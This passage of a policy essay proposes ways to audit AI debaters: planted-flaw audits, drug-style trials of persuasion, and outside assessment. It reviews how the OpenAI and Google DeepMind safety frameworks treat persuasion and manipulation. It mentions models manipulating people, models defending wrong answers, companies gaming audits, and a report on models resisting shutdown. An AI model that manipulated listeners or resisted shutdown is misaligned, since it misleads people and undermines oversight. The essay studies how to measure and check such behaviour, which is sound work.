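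The auditor must first check all the transcripts by hand. If a "sound" transcript contained an unsupported citation, as Onweller and colleagues' results suggest it might, and a judge correctly flagged it, the auditor would record the flag as a false alarm.

Some of the materials for an audit already exist. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides answers with annotated errors for testing debate and other ways of supervising AI. When Zhang and colleagues instructed models to defend wrong answers, the models checking them rejected most of the defences, but no people took part. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. This detection result needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because criticisms can also turn people against a good summary.

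### Trust in the right places

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks trust is important but has long questioned whether people should try to increase it. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she agrees with Confucius that a ruler who can't keep all three of weapons, food and trust should give up trust last. But in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she points out that the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust. She concludes that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim".

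This is a good reason not to judge a debater's disclosures by whether people trust it more or less afterwards. In the invented audit, the warning led people to withhold trust from flawed and sound speeches alike. The disclosures led them to withhold it from more of the flawed speeches, but not from more of the sound ones. Detection and false-alarm rates together therefore come close to measuring what O'Neill wants.

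She might still object to making such an audit compulsory. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study from the UK's assessment of university research, summarises her view that no general mechanism can assess trust, and adds that excessive rules on transparency and accountability can undermine trust. A debating company might learn to pass the audit by highlighting passages for the kinds of claim that auditors test and neglecting the rest. Listeners might then stop checking because the company has a certificate.

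The objection is strongest against a certificate that declares a debater trustworthy. An audit can report something narrower. For example, it might report that untrained people given ten minutes found 70 percent of overstated claims and wrongly flagged 20 percent of sound speeches. A listener still has to decide whether to believe a particular claim, but knows roughly how reliable ten minutes of checking is. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* defends audit on similar grounds, arguing that an audit should affect trust only because, if done well, it can reveal both trustworthiness and untrustworthiness.

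A sponsor can offer evidence besides disclosure, such as a guarantee. The BBC essay describes a shop that takes back unwanted purchases with no questions asked, which suggests that the shop is confident in its goods. A debater's sponsor could similarly promise £100 to anyone who finds a citation that doesn't support the claim it's cited for. Few listeners would check, but the offer would still be too risky for a sponsor whose debater got half its citations wrong.

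### What a drug-style trial would measure

Nature's editors proposed testing AI systems in trials like those for drugs, but they didn't specify what a trial should measure, what the comparison should be, or how much harm would justify refusing approval.

For factual claims, whether listeners end up closer to the truth is a better outcome to measure than how far the debater changes their minds. The persuasion trials have shown how to measure changes of mind, but these are a poor equivalent of a drug's effectiveness. They may benefit only the sponsor, whereas a drug is meant to help the patient who takes it.

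Suppose researchers assign a debater to argue for true and false claims equally often, and it moves people 12 points towards the true claims and 10 points towards the false ones. Its average persuasive effect is 11 points, but people end up only 1 point closer to the truth on average.

Whether that result is good depends on the control group. Compared with people who talked about gardening, the debater's listeners are slightly better informed. But if a one-page fact sheet would have moved people 5 points closer to the truth, the debater is a bad way to inform them. Drug researchers similarly choose whether to compare a new drug with a placebo or with the best existing treatment. A trial could include both a gardening group and a fact-sheet group, and perhaps a third that hears a human advocate.

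A reasonable harm threshold would require that listeners end up no further from the truth than people who never heard the debater. Regulators might also limit how far the debater can move people towards false claims, since an average can hide serious harm on one subject. If the 10-point shift came mostly from claims about vaccines, for example, the 1-point average gain would not make up for it. For claims about values, researchers would need a different benchmark, such as the views of people who had studied the question for several days.

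Google DeepMind (2026) studied manipulation by randomly assigning people to a group without AI, a group with AI under "explicit" steering, or a group with AI under "non-explicit" steering. The study measured changes in both behaviour and attitudes.

The researchers measured how often the model tries to manipulate people (propensity) separately from whether those attempts work (efficacy). A debater that could manipulate people but rarely tries might be safe under its maker's instructions but become dangerous if a campaign wrote the instructions instead.

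The main weakness of the comparison with drugs is that an operator can change a debater with one sentence after approval, as the experiments on concealing identity showed, whereas a pill's chemistry stays the same. Approval would therefore have to cover a particular model with particular instructions and sources, and a substantial change to any of them would require at least some new testing.

### How laboratories treat persuasion

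Large AI companies already test models before release under their own safety frameworks. These frameworks focus on capabilities that could contribute to very serious harm, and were not designed to check whether a debater argues honestly.

An early version of OpenAI's framework listed persuasion as one of four risk categories to track, alongside cybersecurity, models acting autonomously, and biological, nuclear, and similar weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

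OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not specify which criteria they fail. They are more likely to fail on severity than on measurability. Many randomised trials have measured persuasion, but it would be hard to trace thousands of deaths to a chatbot's arguments. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company would do instead, including investigating misuse and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

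Those measures could stop a campaign from using a debater, but they don't show how persuasive or accurate a new model is before release. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. It also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. That omission matters because extra training can make a model considerably more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues found.

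Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the category, now labeled exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company also sets "alert thresholds" to warn before a model reaches the full threshold, but the framework doesn't express either threshold in percentage points.

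The April revision introduced lower thresholds for some other risks, to catch harm that is significant but not severe. It did not add one for manipulation, so a debater that misled a town about preschool subsidies would probably fall far below the existing threshold, however many residents it persuaded.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

An outside assessor could run the planted-flaw audit or the drug-style trial without relying on the developer's word for the results. How much the public learned would depend on what the assessor could see and publish.

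OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for independent testing of the capabilities it tracks, if the company thinks a release warrants it and such testing is available and feasible. This doesn't cover persuasion, which is no longer a tracked capability. The company promises to publish information about its test results for major releases, but may redact or summarise it to protect safety or intellectual property.

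Google DeepMind's 2026 framework allows the company to involve outside experts "as needed". If a model reaches one of the main thresholds and poses a serious, uncontrolled risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments, possibly including test designs and results, and may also consider telling other organisations. None of these provisions gives an assessor the right to publish. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, welcomes several of the changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

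To audit a debater properly, an assessor would need its actual instructions, its search logs and permission to test it with different instructions. Much of this could stay confidential. A company may have good reasons to keep its exact instructions from competitors, and participants in a trial may not want strangers reading their conversations.

However, an assessor should be free to publish the detection and false-alarm rates, who the judges were and how long they had, even when the debater does badly. If the company could remove the false-alarm rate, it could present the warning in the invented audit as a success, because detection rose from 40 to 70 percent.
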